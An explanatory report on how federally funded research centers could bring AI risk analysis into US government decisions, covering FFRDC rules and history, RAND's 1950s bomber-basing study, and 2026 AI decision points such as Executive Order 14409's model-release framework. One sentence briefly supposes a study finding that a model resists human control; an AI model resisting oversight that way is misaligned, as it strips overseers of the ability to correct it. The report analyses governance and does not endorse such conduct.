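# How federally funded research centers could carry AI risk analysis into government decisions

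## What federally funded research centers are

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization funded by the US government and run by an outside contractor, which can be a university, a nonprofit corporation or a company. Each center has a long-term tie to at least one federal agency and works on problems the agency considers part of its mission. The best known include RAND's defense centers, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Such centers shaped American nuclear strategy and air defense during the Cold War. They are one way that analysis of the risks of advanced AI could reach officials with the power to act on it.

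As of February 2026, 12 federal agencies sponsored 41 FFRDCs, alone or jointly, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). The centers carried out over $31 billion of research and development in fiscal year 2024, which was 17% of all federally funded research and development, up from 5% in fiscal year 1953. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 centers, the Defense Department 10 and the National Science Foundation five. Other civilian agencies sponsor the rest, with one to three each.

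### The acquisition rule

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, legally defines these centers. Under the FAR's *Part 35* (2026), a center exists to meet a "special long-term research or development need" that neither the agency's own staff nor its existing contractors can meet as effectively. Before an agency creates a center or changes the basic purpose of an existing one, it must make sure that no other source could meet the need. The government must also have enough expertise to judge the center's work, which an agency new to AI might struggle to provide. The head of the agency must approve the new center or change of purpose and notify the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

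A center's sponsor is the agency that funds it, monitors it and is responsible for its use. Several agencies can share a center if one of them agrees to act as primary sponsor. The sponsor and the center sign a sponsoring agreement, which sets out the center's purpose, what happens to its assets if the agreement ends, and whether it may accept work from anyone else. All of the center's work must fall within its purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. Another agency can use the center only with the sponsor's permission, and only for work that the private sector does not otherwise offer.

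A center gets more access than a normal contract provides. It can see government data and suppliers' data, including sensitive and proprietary material, and it can use government employees and installations. This allows it to compare confidential information from rival manufacturers that would not show their files to each other. The access covers only the government and its suppliers, so it does not give a center the right to enter a private AI company that sells the government nothing.

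In exchange, the center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor, and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning stakes that could bias its advice, such as selling the product it assesses. It may not use its privileged information to compete with industry, and it may not bid against ordinary companies for federal contracts. The parent organization can still bid through its other divisions. Congress has also loosened the bidding ban for three defense laboratories, including Lincoln Laboratory, which may respond to solicitations for research and technology programs.

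A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time. Each renewal requires a review of whether the need persists, whether alternatives exist and whether the center has remained objective. In practice, these relationships last far longer. RAND has run Project Air Force since 1946, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964, as Gallo notes. The Energy Department now often opens its laboratory contracts to competition. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Defense Department was still renewing its contracts without competition, though it had begun to review the centers more thoroughly before renewing them.

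As of late 2026, the rule has two sets of section numbers. The codified text is section 35.017. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, a plainer rewrite of the same part, moves the FFRDC provisions to subpart 35.4, with the general policy at 35.402, sponsoring agreements and the five-year limit at 35.403, and reviews at 35.407. The duties are the same in both. The Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) has required defense contracting officers to use the new text since February 1, 2026. It also includes an older safeguard from the appropriations acts, under which a defense center loses its funding if one of its board members also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for its board.

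Nearly all other agencies have also adopted the interim texts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The FAR Council published its formal proposal for Part 35 on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19. It did not give a date for the final rule.

### Three types, and the university version

The Defense Department sorts FFRDCs into three types, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the official list, uses the same scheme.

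Study and analysis centers advise on policy and strategy. Project Air Force, which RAND runs for the Air Force, is one of ten such centers. It argues for the course an official should take, usually in a report or briefing.

Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency buy and run complicated technology. There are five, and the largest is MITRE's National Security Engineering Center. The centers' engineers help choose a design, write the technical requirements, work out how the parts must fit together and check that the finished system performs.

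The 26 research and development laboratories invent and prototype technology. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Defense Department, is a typical defense example.

The labels are imprecise. MITRE operates six centers for different agencies, and the official list classifies its aviation center as a laboratory, its health care center as a study center, and the other four as systems engineering centers.

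A university affiliated research center (UARC) resembles an FFRDC but belongs to a university and has education as part of its mission. There are 15, including the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), and all have Defense Department sponsors. UARCs have the same long-term tie to a sponsor and the same expectations of objectivity and access, but more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. They also receive lighter oversight. The primary sponsor of a defense FFRDC must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract, while a UARC's sponsor oversees policy and contracts more generally. UARCs are defined by department policy, not by statute. In fiscal year 2023, federal agencies committed $355,000 to the smallest UARC and $963 million to the largest.

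### How small the policy-study part is

Most of the $31 billion total pays for laboratories rather than think tanks, and about two thirds goes to the Energy Department's 16 centers. The figures below, from Gallo, cover federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024, which is somewhat less than a center's whole budget.

| Center | Operator | Type | Spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
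| Arroyo Center | RAND | Study and analysis | $37.7 |
| Project Air Force | RAND | Study and analysis | $47.8 |
| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | Study and analysis | $71.5 |
| Aerospace FFRDC | The Aerospace Corporation | Systems engineering | $1,309.8 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Laboratory | $1,360.6 |
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Systems engineering | $1,431.7 |
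| Sandia National Laboratories | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Laboratory | $4,584.0 |

RAND's three defense centers together spent $157 million, half of one percent of the total. MITRE's defense center spent nine times as much, and Sandia spends $157 million in about 13 days. All ten study and analysis centers together spent roughly $885 million, or 2.8% of the total. A MITRE center that works on health care programs and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Systems and Analyses Center accounted for more than half of that.

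This proportion is long-standing. Long-range strategic studies drew public attention to the centers in the 1950s because some of the studies disputed established military policy. Yet *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), from the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research arm of Congress, reports that the people who did such work never exceeded 1% of the centers' staff. Influence on policy has evidently never required much money by the standards of federal research. But the small scale means that few analysts are available at any time, and Congress further limits the supply by capping the technical staff time that defense centers may sell to the Department of Defense each year.

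### Origins

The centers grew out of the Second World War. When the war began, nearly all of the country's scientists worked in universities and private industry, and the armed forces had no large scientific establishment, so the government obtained the scientists' help through contracts. APL dates from 1942, when Johns Hopkins scientists began working on how to make anti-aircraft fire hit its targets. Los Alamos and the other atomic laboratories followed under the Manhattan Project.

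When the war ended, most of these scientists wanted to return to their universities, and some commanders, including General Henry "Hap" Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, feared losing them. In March 1946 the Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a $10 million contract for Project RAND, a program to study intercontinental warfare. The first report came out two months later and was on the design of an artificial satellite. Placing the project inside an aircraft manufacturer soon caused trouble. Douglas's competitors distrusted the arrangement, and Douglas believed the government was withholding contracts from it to look fair. In 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation, with initial money from the Ford Foundation.

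Lincoln Laboratory began in 1951, after the Air Force, Army and Navy asked MIT for a laboratory devoted to air defense. Gallo mistakenly dates its founding to the Second World War, perhaps confusing it with MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which worked on radar and closed when the war ended. MITRE followed in 1958 and the Aerospace Corporation in 1960. Aerospace was a technical adviser to the Air Force and had no hardware of its own to sell. Both were a new kind of center. Weapons had come to depend on so many interlocking technologies that the services needed engineers who could deal with the manufacturers on equal terms.

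For two decades the centers had no common rules. Each agency wrote its own terms, and questions such as who owned a center's assets or could release its studies were settled case by case. In November 1967 the Federal Council for Science and Technology, a coordinating body of the science agencies, replaced the older name "federal contract research center" with FFRDC and listed criteria: at least 70% federal funding, a relationship of about five years or more, and an average annual budget of at least $500,000. These criteria mostly described existing centers. Binding policy came in a 1984 letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, and its principles were added to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 1990.

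The Defense Department had sponsored more than 70 centers at one time or another since the war, but only ten remained in 1995. Most of the others survived as organizations but lost the special status, as APL did. There are still ten today, and Congress restricts the creation of new ones.

### Why the government wanted outsiders

Pay was the most practical reason. At a conference in October 1945, the Air Force's planners concluded that civil service salaries and personnel rules would keep them from assembling a first-rate scientific group inside the government. They also expected scientists to balk at a project under direct military administration. A contractor could hire whom it liked and pay what the market required. The arrangement later caused resentment when civil servants and center staff worked on the same project for very different salaries.

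The Office of Technology Assessment explains that an agency normally sets a minimum quality and buys from the lowest bidder who meets it, but with an FFRDC the government seeks the best quality it can get and protects itself by capping total spending. A large company does much the same when it buys paper from the cheapest supplier but hires the best law firm it can afford.

Continuity was the second attraction. A team that expects to exist in ten years can learn an agency's problems, build its own methods and remember what the agency tried before. An ordinary contractor has to win each new contract and may have to break up its team when it loses one. The long-term relationship also saves time. A center already under contract can answer an urgent question in weeks or months, while a competition for a new contract takes several months before work starts. The founders of RAND would have been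 wary of this advantage, because they put the project in California partly to keep officials in Washington from interrupting it with daily requests.

The centers were also supposed to be able to give candid advice, because they were outside both the chain of command and the market. A government employee or an officer can find it hard to criticize a weapon that his own commander ordered, and a manufacturer has an obvious reason to praise what it sells. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the ideal as commitment to "the objectives (not always the policies) of the sponsor". An Air Force center, for example, should want the Air Force to succeed and should be willing to tell it that a favored plan will fail.

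Parts of this case have weakened with time. Consulting firms now sell many services that only the centers could offer in 1950. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, argued in 2012 that private systems engineering firms were at least as good as the FFRDCs, and that reforms in 2009 had produced a fair number of firms without conflicts of interest. Its members would gain if work moved to private firms, so the claim deserves some skepticism. But the Defense Business Board, a panel that advises the Defense Department, agreed in 2016 that for-profit companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from a center. It still saw sound reasons to use the centers where conflicts of interest, confidential company information or long institutional memory mattered. At least the first two matter in assessing a powerful AI model, because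 the best-informed companies are the ones that build the models, and they have secrets to protect from one another.

### Independence, access and sponsor capture

To carry such an assessment to an official, a center must first be independent, meaning it has no stake in the answer. The acquisition rule addresses this mainly by removing commercial temptations. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies in line with the rules. The finding concerns policies and practices, so it doesn't show how good or frank the studies were.

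The second condition is access to information. A center has broad legal privileges, but officials still decide what to share with it. During the Cold War, the rules that kept secret programs separate sometimes prevented center analysts from seeing information that would have helped their studies. Analysts studying AI could lack even more of the information they need, because much of the relevant evidence belongs to private developers.

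The third is the danger of sponsor capture, in which a center's questions, methods or findings bend toward what its sponsor wants. The same agency approves the work, pays for it, judges whether the center has remained objective and decides whether to renew the agreement. The acquisition rule does not require an outside reviewer.

A sponsor could go as far as forcing out a center's director, as the Army did in 1961. Its Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins had run since 1948, had a troubled relationship with the service almost from the start. Many of the researchers thought their job was to study all aspects of warfare, while the Army mostly wanted help with logistics and supply. When the Army demanded the removal of the director, Ellis Johnson, the university refused. The two sides ended the contract, and the Army set up a new body, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), which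 took over the research program, the staff and even the leases, but not Johnson. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's history, the organization lost none of its ability to do research, and the history records no finding that changed as a result. But the staff had noticed what happened, and one senior member joked that RAC stood for "Relax and Cooperate".

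## How a RAND study changed where American bombers were based

In the early 1950s the United States relied on the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear strike force, to deter a Soviet attack. Most of these bombers could not fly from an American base to the Soviet Union and back without refueling, so the Air Force planned to move them to bases abroad as soon as a war began. A small RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter concluded that Soviet atomic bombs could wreck most of the force on the ground. The team recommended keeping the bombers at home and using the foreign bases only for brief refueling stops. The Air Force accepted much of this advice, and the study became the standard example of a research center changing military policy.

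### From the cost of bases to the survival of bombers

In 1951 the Air Force was planning a large program of base construction overseas, and it asked RAND how to acquire, build and maintain the bases as cheaply as possible. Wohlstetter was reluctant at first to take on what looked like a routine logistics problem. The political scientist Bruce L. R. Smith later made the project the main case study of his book *The RAND Corporation* (1966).

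Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) asked what a bomber force based in each place could accomplish in a war, instead of just comparing the costs of construction and supply in different countries, as a literal answer would have done. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* compared locations by four distances: from the base to its targets, to favorable entry points into Soviet air defenses, to its supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. Moving a base closer to the Soviet Union shortens the flight to the target and opens up better routes, but it also lengthens the supply line and makes the base easier to bomb.

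The danger of attack had grown since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. An air force attacked with ordinary explosives could scatter its aircraft around a field and repair the damage after each raid. But the team estimated that a single 40-kiloton bomb, about twice as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80% of the exposed aircraft, buildings and people on most bases, even if it missed by several thousand feet. A base that was cheap to build could therefore be very expensive once planners included the cost of the bombers they would lose there.

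By 1956, even RAND's description of how the project started had replaced the old question with the new one. The preface to *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) traces the work to the summer of 1951 and to questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force headquarters. It describes the subject as the "effectiveness of our strike force under atomic attack" and does not mention the construction bill.

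### The basing systems compared

The Air Force's plan for 1956 relied on about 1,600 B-47s, medium jet bombers that could strike a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. The rest of the force consisted of about 300 older B-36 heavy bombers, a wing of new B-52s and 720 tanker aircraft. In peacetime most of the bombers would stay on 30 American bases, 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry by the routes they would have to fly.

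If war broke out, nearly all the American medium bombers would go overseas. Each wing needed about 40 transport flights to bring its people and equipment, and its bombers would sit on the foreign base for several days before their first strike. Soviet light bombers could reach a third of the overseas operating bases, and Soviet medium bombers could reach all of them. Most of the bases were also within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor, so an attacker could arrive with little warning.

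The team kept the B-47 and compared four ways of using it:

- **Advanced overseas bases:** The bombers operate from bases near the Soviet Union for the whole war. The team gave this system better radar, more fighters and more protection against blast than the Air Force had planned.
- **Intermediate overseas bases:** The bombers operate from foreign bases farther back, such as those in Labrador and Newfoundland.
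- **Air refueling:** The bombers stay on American bases, and tankers refuel them in flight.
- **Ground refueling:** The bombers stay on American bases and land briefly overseas to take on fuel on their way to and from the target.

Air refueling kept the bombers away from vulnerable foreign bases, but it was expensive. Using tankers to extend the B-47's reach to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the force, and extending it to 5,200 multiplied the cost by ten, because each additional tanker added less distance than the last.

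A refueling base, by contrast, added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, not counting the cost of defending the base. Bombers would land at fields near Soviet territory at irregular times and stay two or three hours. The team also proposed having more fields than the traffic required and parking dummy bombers on some of them. A Soviet attack on such a field would probably hit concrete and fuel tanks rather than bombers, and the Air Force could bury, duplicate or repair those.

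Wohlstetter and colleagues mostly compared these systems by the three-year cost of destroying a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets. They also calculated how many targets each system could destroy on a fixed budget. In both analyses the Soviet Union struck first, and in most of the campaigns the two sides then took turns attacking. The American side could choose the best routes and tactics for each system, and the Soviet side could adapt its attacks and defenses in response.

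The team also varied the size of the Soviet attack on SAC. Its moderate case assumed 120 bombs of 100 kilotons each and 400 TU-4s, which were Soviet copies of the American B-29. The low case had 30 bombs and the high case 240. The table's costs assume buying the whole force new, while the $40 billion budget was in addition to equipment the Air Force already owned.

| System | Cost, low threat (billions) | Cost, moderate threat (billions) | Cost, high threat (billions) | Targets destroyed for $40 billion, moderate threat |
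|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground refueling | $22.4 | $26.4 | $34.3 | 501 |
| Advanced overseas bases | $32.5 | $47.1 | $64.4 | 165 |
| Air refueling | $40.1 | $45.9 | $63.7 | 88 |

Moving the bases part of the way back was worse than keeping them overseas or bringing them all home. Under the moderate threat, an intermediate system around the edges of the Soviet Union cost $54.3 billion, and one in Labrador and Newfoundland cost $77.7 billion. These bases were far enough from the targets that the bombers needed many tankers, but they were outside the main American radar network and had too little warning to get their bombers into the air. An official seeking a compromise between home and overseas basing might well have picked this option.

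### Working through one comparison

The difference between advanced overseas bases and ground refueling under the moderate threat comes down to a few sums. The overseas system needed 1,020 bombers in its operating force, 273 to replace losses in the air and 1,500 to replace losses on the ground:

1,020 + 273 + 1,500 = 2,793 bombers

The ground-refueled system needed 1,230 in its operating force and 395 to replace losses on the ground. It had no separate reserve for losses in the air because it sent every available bomber on each strike:

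1,230 + 395 = 1,625 bombers

The bombers cost $27.4 billion in the overseas system and $15.9 billion in the other, or about $9.8 million each over three years in both. The overseas system therefore spent $11.5 billion more on aircraft. It also spent $19.7 billion on bases, tankers and base defenses, compared with $10.5 billion for ground refueling, a difference of $9.2 billion. Together these make up the whole gap:

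$11.5 billion + $9.2 billion = $20.7 billion

More than half of that gap came from bombers bought only to replace others destroyed on the ground. The overseas system needed 1,105 more of these replacements than the ground-refueled system, at a cost of about $10.8 billion. Without either system's reserve for ground losses, the overseas system would still cost roughly $10 billion more. Some of that money paid for defenses against Soviet attack, but Wohlstetter and colleagues found that refueling stations were much cheaper than full operating bases even ignoring the danger of attack.

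The contrast was sharper under a fixed budget. $40 billion could buy almost the same number of bombers for the overseas system (3,767) as for the ground-refueled system (3,787). But the overseas system needed 1,950 of its bombers to replace ground losses and 817 to replace air losses, which left 1,000 to operate, while the ground-refueled system could operate 3,137. The larger force could also overwhelm Soviet air defenses, so each bomber had a better chance of getting through, and the number of targets destroyed rose faster than the number of bombers. This is why the ground-refueled system's threefold advantage in operating bombers gave it a threefold advantage in targets destroyed, even though the overseas system could draw on its reserves in later strikes.

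### How well the result held up

The ranking held under several changes in the assumptions. In one test, each system prepared for a certain level of Soviet strength and then met a stronger enemy. The air-refueled system destroyed only 13 targets, the overseas system 67, and the ground-refueled system about 265. In another test, the United States lost every overseas refueling base, perhaps because its allies withdrew permission to use them. The bombers had to fly one-way missions and land in the nearest neutral country, but they still destroyed 206 targets, more than twice as many as the air-refueled system did in the main comparison.

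Air Force leaders also had a serious argument that forward bases would allow more strikes because flights would be shorter. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952) considered whether a force based overseas could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes as the same force flying from home. The full report addressed the argument by comparing forces with equal budgets. Even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often, the ground-refueled force could destroy targets faster, because the overseas force had to spend so much on supplies, defenses and replacements for bombers that never took off.

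Some of the assumptions favored the recommended plan. The comparison assumed that all the American home bases were well inside the early-warning network and that SAC could evacuate its bombers in time. But many bases were too close to the edge of the radar coverage planned for 1956. The team estimated that a surprise attack using 120 bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers at home, and that adequate warning would cut this to under 20%. The overseas system also relied on American bases at the start of the war, so it benefited from the same assumptions, but the ground-refueled system relied on those bases for the whole campaign.

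The choice of targets mattered too. Most of the detailed comparisons concerned Soviet industry, and Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that overseas bases had advantages for other missions. Bombers trying to slow an advancing army might have to respond quickly and coordinate with tactical aircraft nearby. In a limited war fought with conventional explosives, the risk of an atomic attack on the bases would be much smaller, so operating from them would make more sense. The team answered that the Air Force could convert refueling stations into operating bases if it needed them.

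### From briefing to decision

The finding reached the Air Force mainly through briefings. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work in 1952. The team finished the first phase in 1953, wrote a short summary, and presented the results throughout the Air Staff and at several Air Force commands. Accounts of the study usually put the number of briefings at 92. The full report of nearly 400 pages came out in April 1954, after the main decision, to document the argument in detail.

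SAC was the audience that most resisted the study, which was a civilian critique of its own plan. But SAC had also helped with the research. Wohlstetter's acknowledgments thank officers on its staff and on the Air Staff, and the report draws on SAC's plans for moving overseas and for evacuating its home bases. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952), a working paper, lists SAC's existing and planned overseas bases and suggests removing some of the vulnerable ones. An outside group without this access could have told the Air Force only that airfields are vulnerable in general, not how many bombers it would lose under its own plan.

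The Air Staff appointed an ad hoc committee to check the analysis, and the committee reported on September 1, 1953. Smith emphasizes a direct appeal that RAND made to General Thomas White, then acting chief of staff, while the review dragged on. That autumn the Air Force Council, a committee of senior generals, endorsed the main recommendations.

By early 1954 the Air Force no longer planned to operate all its medium bombers from overseas bases. Some wings would fly from the United States and stop at foreign fields on the way, much as the team had proposed. The change was easier because the Air Force had already chosen most of the foreign sites and could use them for refueling. The recommended system also needed about as many bombers as the Air Force was already buying and somewhat fewer tankers.

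### Why an earlier RAND study had failed

In 1950 Edwin Paxson of RAND completed *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis*, which is generally regarded as the first major systems analysis, according to a history of RAND by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Systems analysis compares possible courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. Paxson's group tried to find the best force for bombing the Soviet Union. They calculated the results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs, according to Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997).

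The calculations favored large numbers of cheap, slow turboprop bombers over the fast jets that the Air Force wanted, and the Air Force rejected the study. Its generals, many of them former bomber pilots, disliked a plan that treated aircraft and their crews as expendable. RAND's analysts also faced a more basic difficulty, which they called the specification problem. A computer could search for the best force by a given measure, but someone first had to choose the measure, and a different choice could produce a different bomber. As Hounshell notes, the analysts also had to ask whether anyone could optimize something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war.

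The basing team avoided much of this trouble by attempting less. It accepted the bombers the Air Force had already ordered and compared a handful of ways to use them, so that an officer could see why one did better. It set a minimum chance of survival for the crews in its campaigns. The team did not claim to have found the ideal system, and it spent much of its effort testing whether the ranking changed when the Soviet force was stronger, the allies left or the bombers took different routes. A general could doubt any single estimate and still accept the recommendation. The timing was also better, because the Air Force was about to pay for the bases and had asked for advice about them.

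### How much the study changed

RAND had good reasons to present the study as a success. It taught a five-day course on systems analysis to officers and civilian officials in 1955 and 1959. *Analysis for military decisions* (Quade 2000), the book of the lectures, includes the basing study as a case history near the beginning. INFORMS credits the study with helping to turn American strategy toward deterrence based on a force that could survive a first strike and retaliate.

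Hounshell considers the basing study highly influential in RAND's success during the 1950s, but he complains that Smith, and later Fred Kaplan and Gregg Herken, interpret RAND largely through it, which he compares to describing an elephant from its tail. Green's *Science, Government, and the Case of RAND* warns that case studies in general risk being trivial if they are narrow and generalizing from too little if they are broad. The basing study is famous because it worked, so it is not evidence of how often such studies work.

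The Air Force would probably have relied less on overseas operating bases by 1960 even if RAND had never studied them. Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves attributed the Air Force's revisions to the growing Soviet stockpile of atomic bombs. The Air Force had already planned to keep its heavy bombers based in the United States and use foreign fields mainly for staging, which was part of the system the team later recommended. The B-52, which entered service in 1955, and the KC-135 jet tanker, which followed in 1957, also made it much easier to attack from the United States without landing abroad.

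SAC continued to use overseas bases, however. From 1957 it kept some B-47s on alert in Britain, Morocco and Spain, ready to take off at short notice. This was safer than leaving whole wings on foreign airfields for days, but it put aircraft back in the places the team had warned about.

In 1956, three years after the Air Force had accepted RAND's main recommendations, RAND found in a follow-up study that new Soviet bombers or missiles could still destroy the strike force on the ground. The radar network had large holes, and SAC responded too slowly to warnings. RAND proposed about fifty measures, which would cost roughly 5% of what the government already planned to spend on SAC and its defense.

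In February 1954, two months before the full basing report appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses they had recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile that arrived with almost no warning. The full report also mentioned the danger but left it to later work, since its own analysis stopped at 1961. Over the following decade, the United States relied increasingly on missiles in underground silos and on submarines, and the question of where to base the B-47s disappeared when the aircraft were retired.

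The study probably made the Air Force change its plans sooner than it otherwise would have, and gave it a clear reason to do so. Officials also learned from the study to count the bombers that would survive an attack instead of all the bombers they owned. That idea outlasted the B-47 and applied equally well to missiles.

### The chain from question to decision

The basing study depended on a decision-maker who still had a choice to make, access to secret data, freedom to restate the question, a comparison of real options, and persistence. The Air Force controlled much of this. It had construction money to spend and had not yet settled how to use the bases, so a finding in 1953 could still affect the plan. In a retrospective on its work for the Air Force, RAND recalls having wide access to the service's operations, technology, intelligence and plans, and the freedom to approach problems in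 its own way. Had the Air Force insisted on a literal answer to its first question, it might have received sound advice on how to build bases cheaply, but in dangerous places.

RAND found the better question and turned it into a comparison that officers could check, then had to keep presenting the result while people who disliked it held reviews. Its long-term contract helped, because Wohlstetter's team needed about two years to reach the first decision and was still working on the problem in 1956.

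## Finding the decision that a risk analysis can inform

AI risk analysts, like RAND's basing team before them, need a decision that is still open. In December 2026 the federal government had several such decisions, though many were voluntary, secret or both.

| Decision | Who decides | When | Legal force | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | Director of the National Security Agency | When a developer submits a model | Opens a voluntary process | Classified cyber tests |
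| Who gets early access to such a model | The developer and federal officials | Before general release | Voluntary | Partly developers' customer lists |
| Whether to restrict exports of a model | Commerce Department | At any time | Binding | Whatever the department gathers |
| Whether a civilian agency may use a high-impact AI system | The agency and its chief AI officer | Before use | Binding on the agency | Agency tests and vendors' documents |
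| Whether to field an autonomous weapon | Senior Pentagon officials | Before development and before fielding | Binding within the department | Military tests |
| Whether a company's safety controls are adequate | The company and its board | December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 | Voluntary | Auditors the company hires |

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of the order concerns defending government networks. Section 3, which covers the release of new models, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a four-step process.

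The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, lead the work and set the score above which a model needs special attention. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so an outside analyst may not know what the tests measure or what the threshold is.

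The director of the NSA then decides whether a particular model is a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials. Under the order, this designation depends only on cyber capability, so a study showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that it resists human control, would not affect it. The framework that followed may be broader. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks.

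Next, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. This access comes before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. According to Axios, the framework calls for high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and a review by officials from several offices. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a near-final model makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems found.

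Finally, the developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use the model early to strengthen their defenses. Officials might want an outside analysis of which organizations would gain most from early access and which would be most likely to leak or misuse the model.

The order creates no power to delay a release, whatever the tests find. It says it creates no mandatory licensing or permitting requirement, and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. According to PBS, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". PBS also quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the NSA's way of choosing models would be vague.

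The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't make clear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. Proposals to make FFRDCs the assessors would fill that gap. The Commerce Department already has a testing center, CAISSI (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the order gives the institute only a consulting role, and the NSA makes the final decision on designation.

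### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, but declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules (Fortune, 2026).

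Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group acted because the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, participating companies or legal basis. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had also signed a letter asking for the framework to be published.

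The government answered the lawsuit on October 30 by withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the government's letter and document index. One record is a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another is a draft of the executive order from May. The other 28 are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access. Officials say they derived this information from confidential customer lists. The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and executive privilege, among other grounds.

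In the index, the messages about partners begin on June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. An analyst who waited for the final text would have been too late to inform the first decisions.

The secrecy also makes it hard to design a useful study. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public does not know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share models with foreign governments. A center with cleared staff could learn the answers if its sponsor chose to share them, but a university group or think tank without that access would have to guess which findings officials could use.

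### Whether the process is licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, it said. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

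The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that openly distrusts the administration, but much of its evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements, which establish that the government asked for a delay and the company agreed. The think tank infers that OpenAI feared export controls. That is reasonable given the timing, but the statements do not establish it. A developer is still officially free to refuse to submit a model, but it would have to consider what else the government might do, of which the Commerce Department had just given an example.

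If this argument is right, the most important decision is the informal one about when a company may release its model to everyone. Analysis could matter a great deal to that decision, but the order names no official to make it and sets no standard for it. An analyst would need to know who was talking to the company.

### Export controls, purchasing and military use

Export controls have much more legal force than the order. The Commerce Department can act quickly, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of its export control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. A center could supply evidence about what a model can do, whether foreign users could get the same capability elsewhere, and how much a restriction would help. But it would need to prepare the analysis in advance, because officials might decide within days.

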